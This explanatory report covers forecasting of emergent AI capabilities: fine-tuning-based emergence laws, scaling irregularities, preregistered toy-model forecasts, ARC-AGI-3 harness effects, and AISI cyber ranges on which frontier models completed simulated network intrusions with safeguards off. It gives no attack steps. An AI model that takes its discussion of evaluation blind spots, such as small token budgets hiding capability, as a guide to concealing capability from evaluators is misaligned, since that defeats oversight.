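A theory of emergence would be most useful to people who must act before a capability appears, such as developers deciding when to add safeguards. If the toy findings held for large models, forecasters would begin by testing current models on each part of a task and multiplying the success rates. They would expect an all-or-nothing score to stay low and then climb quickly, so an early failure wouldn't reassure them. Because the onset of a capability varies between seeds, they would forecast a probability instead of a date, for example that 30% of training runs at a given size will produce the capability. They would also fine-tune smaller models on the task to check whether those models already have most of what it requires.

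Small errors in the success rates of the parts grow when the rates are multiplied, however. If the success rate on each part is known only to be between 87% and 93%, the success rate on a task with ten independent parts could be anything from 25% to 48%. A model may also do worse on the parts when it has to combine them. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, reports from its *CyScenarioBench* benchmark that models often do well on single tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put such tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. Multiplying the separate scores would then overestimate success on the whole task. The forecasting methods that researchers have tested don't rely on multiplying scores in this way.

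### Fine-tuning smaller models for early warning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that still perform at chance on a task can show when larger ones will succeed. They measured scale by pretraining loss, because models with the same loss tend to do equally well on a task whatever their size. They then described emergence with a bent line:

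accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

Here L is a model's loss, B is chance-level accuracy, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and A is the rate at which accuracy rises as loss falls below E. If B is 25%, E is 1.9 and A is 100 percentage points per unit of loss, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25% and a model with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of the task moved E towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with what they call an emergence law:

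E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. To make a forecast, they fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted the law, and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is an estimate of the loss at which prompting alone will start to work.

The method was tested on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. The fit used only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, and the forecasts were compared with the points where emergence occurred in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tasks were MMLU, grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable (CoLA). All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of next-token loss) of the true point.

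To find out how far ahead the method works, the researchers removed the later checkpoints and repeated the fit:

| Task | Training computation at emergence, relative to the best model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These figures count any forecast within 0.1 nats as a success, which is generous. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, doubling both the size and the training data of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens would take four times the computation and lower its loss by only about 0.09 nats. If an ability appeared within that range, someone who simply predicted that it would appear just beyond the best existing model would also be counted as right. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, so the law probably adds information, but the table is weak evidence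 of how much. For GSM8K, the researchers also counted the earliest success even though a slightly later fit had failed.

All of these forecasts were of results that already existed. Snell and colleagues made a forecast that nobody could check, for APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. Using the law, they predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would show emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion.

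The emergence law doesn't include component skills and would work equally well if the ability had no parts, so its success supports using fine-tuning as an early warning but doesn't support the product rule. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out a hidden capability. They also warn that the method may be less effective for AI agents, whose tasks can require many skills at once. That would be a serious limitation, because governments worry most about sudden gains in such tasks.

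Forecasting is much easier once models have begun to improve. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for predicting scores that had already risen above chance.

### How often scores follow a predictable trend

Even after a model has begun to improve on a task, its scores may not follow a simple curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained language models of several sizes. They checked whether performance rose in a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, since a forecaster can extend a straight line to larger models. Performance closely fit a straight line on 18 tasks (39%).

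On the other 28 tasks (61%), scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or followed an S-shaped curve. Only the S-shaped curve, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, resembles emergence. The 61% figure therefore measures how often simple extrapolation fails, and overstates how often capabilities appear suddenly.

Lourie and colleagues attribute the irregularity to the choice of data, the task and the details of the experiment. Data matters because researchers have to measure loss on some particular text. When they measured it on web text, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve sooner at answering questions about a conversation than models trained on another, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code. This complicates a second result from Snell and colleagues, who correctly predicted which of two versions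 of OpenLLaMA would reach the MMLU threshold first. They compared the versions by loss on one collection of web text, and another collection might have led to a different prediction.

Experimental details can change the shape of the curve as well as its position. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. In another case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. Some of the irregular tasks may therefore become predictable with better experiments, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge.

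More encouragingly, the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds closely to capability when the pretraining data stays the same, even if researchers change the model's size, architecture or tokenizer. This condition is hard to meet at the frontier because developers have good reason to change the data for each new model. Forecasts from loss should work best for a larger version of an existing model and worst for a model built in a new way.

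### Forecasts registered before the results

A forecast is more convincing when it is recorded before the result exists. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) recorded such a forecast for induction, the ability to continue repeated text. The warning sign was the appearance of the previous-token head, which forms earlier and which induction heads depend on.

Howe first trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, varying only the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, always 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. He then fixed this interval as a rule and recorded it publicly before training new networks. Emergence fell within the interval in 10 of 10 runs of a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a new language.

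A rule based on the training loss ranked the original 30 runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice, because the loss fell when induction was already appearing. The small improvements in behaviour before the jump were unrelated to its timing. So testing only what the networks could do would have given a forecaster little warning, while looking inside them would have left about 15% of the training time to prepare.

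Howe also looked for conditions in which the alarm would fail. In one artificial language, knowing the previous token was useful on its own, so the earlier head formed even in networks that could not develop induction. The alarm went off in all ten of those runs. Requiring an early behavioural sign at the same time removed the false alarms. A forecaster who watches a single component can therefore see progress towards the full capability when the network has learned that component's skill for another purpose.

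The fixed interval no longer held when Howe changed how the networks trained. Halving either the learning rate or the number of examples per step made the wait after the alarm about 2.3 times as long. The alarm's relative position was more stable, at about 84% of the way to emergence. A new rule based on this proportion predicts emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it was right in all five runs at another learning rate. But it is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,000, the new rule predicts a range 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 for the old one.

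This is the best available evidence that the appearance of a part can forecast the appearance of the whole, but it comes from a single-author preprint, and the forecasts concern toy models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. The earlier head also formed before induction in the public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, so the order transfers to these larger models. But the forecasting rule is untested in them. All the Pythia models that Howe examined acquired induction at the same point, after about 2.1 billion tokens, so there were no differences in timing to predict.

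The recorded forecasts for frontier capabilities come from AI models' judgement, not from a theory of how capabilities combine. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a "time capsule" in which AI models predict benchmark scores after April 2026. The models all predicted that scores would keep rising through 2027 but differed widely on how far. Scoring those predictions later will test the models' judgement rather than compositional theory.

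### The frontier record in 2026

Frontier models have recently shown both steady average progress and abrupt gains. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, rose by about 14 to 16 points a year between 2024 and September 2026. Within that period, the best score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose from almost zero to well over 50% in six months.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive environments that the model has to explore without being told how they work. A harness is the software that connects a model to such a test and manages what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, which appear here with the best earlier results that ARC Prize had verified:

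| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Benchmark's release | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | July evaluation | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A compositional theory can explain these numbers too easily. ARC Prize says the test requires a model to gather information, work out how the environment behaves, identify a goal, and plan. If the score were the chance that all four abilities worked, and all were equally reliable, each one's success rate would have risen from 27% in March to 74% in July and 89% in September. If the test needed ten abilities, the rates would have been 59%, 89% and 95%. Both accounts fit the scores exactly, because nobody measured the abilities separately.

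Many other things changed between March and September. Anthropic made two of the models and OpenAI made the third, and they probably differ in training data and methods as well as in size. The last two rows show how much the score can change even with the same model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations to reuse earlier work. Switching to it raised the score by 37 points, even though the model ran at a lower reasoning setting and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

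Developers and testers don't always agree on which harness is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI attributes a higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol to a newer programming interface and two extra settings. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses built to solve the benchmark are not. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a specialised system with a reported score of 100% on the public practice environments in July, the same month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the restricted set. These scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different environments, but a chart that mixed them would show a large jump.

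Selection also matters. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, since an easy test would be useless within months. Scores on these tests therefore start low. If models improve at all, some of the tests will show rapid gains, and those are the ones people remember.

An even sharper jump came in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated attack on a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs.

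The product rule allows such a jump. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is very likely at least 78%. If the attack consisted of 30 equal and independent steps, the model would need to succeed at each step more than 99% of the time to reach that rate. A model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish the attack only 4% of the time and would probably fail every run in a short series of tests. But these per-step rates are invented, and the result that AISI highlighted was all-or-nothing, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed near the end or at the beginning.

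The test was also easier than AISI had planned, because a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. These conditions limit what the result implies about attacks on real companies, but they don't obviously explain the difference between the models, unless the older one missed the opening that the mistake created.

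### Partial credit on a 32-step attack

An earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, makes progress on the component steps easier to see. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports both the average number of steps each model completed and the number of full successes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

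The simplest compositional model assumes that the steps come in a fixed order, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that the first failure ends the attempt. The average number of completed steps out of n is then

p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

If the 32 steps were equal and independent, a model that completed 16 on average would need a success probability p of about 0.953 on each step. It would then complete all 32 in about 22% of attempts (0.953^32).

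Opus 4.6 finished none of the ten full-length attempts averaged in AISI's chart. If each attempt had a 22% chance of success, as the model of equal steps predicts, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twelve. The result is some evidence against that model, but not enough to reject it.

If one step were a bottleneck, the same average would lead to a different forecast. Suppose every model can do the first 16 steps, the 17th is hard, and any model that passes it finishes the task. A model that never passes the 17th step averages 16 steps and never finishes. A model that passes it 38% of the time averages 22 steps and finishes 38% of the time.

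| Model | Average steps | Observed full successes | Equal steps predict | One hard step predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% | 38% |

The bottleneck account fits slightly better, although the comparison is biased in its favor because the hard step was placed at 17 after the results were known. The failed attempts also fit it better. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If all steps were equally hard, failed attempts would average about 13 steps, compared with 16 if there were a single hard step. With only seven failures, the difference could be due to chance.

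The step at which each attempt stopped would be much more informative than the average score. If most attempts stopped at the same step, a forecaster should study that step and ignore the average. AISI saw something like this on Cooling Tower, its other test range at the time, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A later version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

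The assumption that the first failure ends an attempt is also unrealistic, because an agent can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose each try at a step succeeds half the time. With at most three tries per step, the agent gets through each step 87.5% of the time and finishes all 32 steps in about 1% of attempts. With up to ten tries per step, the same model finishes in 97% of attempts.

This is why the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during an attempt, matters so much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that three of the five models they examined on The Last Ones were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early at a low score, and a later version of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high one. Sharing one budget across the whole attempt also makes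 the steps depend on one another, since an agent that uses many tokens on an early step has fewer left for the rest.

Partial credit gave some warning. Every model before Mythos Preview scored zero on complete attacks, but Opus 4.6's average showed that models could already get halfway. A forecaster who assumed the steps were equally hard would have expected a complete attack soon, and one who suspected a bottleneck would have wanted to identify the hard step, but neither could have worked out a date from the averages.

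### What surprise implies for policy

Some people conclude from this record that governments should treat surprise as a permanent risk. AISI's estimates support this view. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

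The Zero Energy result surprised AISI again. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI tests models continually and often gets access to them before release, so inattention is unlikely to explain its surprise.

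If even such an organisation can't see gains coming, defences have to be ready before tests show that they are needed. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, took roughly this position. He wrote that the pace of progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", according to Help Net Security, but warned that the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network. Snell and colleagues also argue for forecasts partly because policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

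Testing only finished products would also miss some capability gains. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the version AISI tested first. Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure the success rate rose, but the newer version was also the first to finish Cooling Tower. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump in capability without a new release.

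Others attribute the surprise mainly to poor measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument about all-or-nothing scores in 2023, and McFadyen and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, make a similar one about token budgets. In their experiments, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Newer models also tended to score higher when given large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations, and an evaluator who later raises the budget will see all of that progress at once.

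More tokens don't help everywhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that researchers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the token limit added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of token budgets and compare generations at equal budgets.

AISI's trend estimates had similar limits. To keep results comparable, it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, far below the 100 million it allowed on The Last Ones. Only six of its tasks took a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could handle. Because the best models can solve nearly all of these tasks, AISI can't use them to measure how fast those models are improving.

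The disagreement is about whether better measurement would have removed the surprise. The Last Ones suggests it would have removed some of it, because partial scores showed progress that counting only full successes missed. Zero Energy is harder to explain that way, because even knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got, which would have helped, a forecaster would still have needed to predict how much its successors would improve. The methods of Snell and colleagues and of Howe have not been shown to work for agents of this kind.

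If a surprising capability gain is explained as a measurement problem, that is as much a reason for concern as for reassurance. If a model failed a test only because the evaluator gave it a small budget or a poor harness, the capability already existed, and anyone willing to use a larger budget or a better harness could have used it before the evaluator knew.
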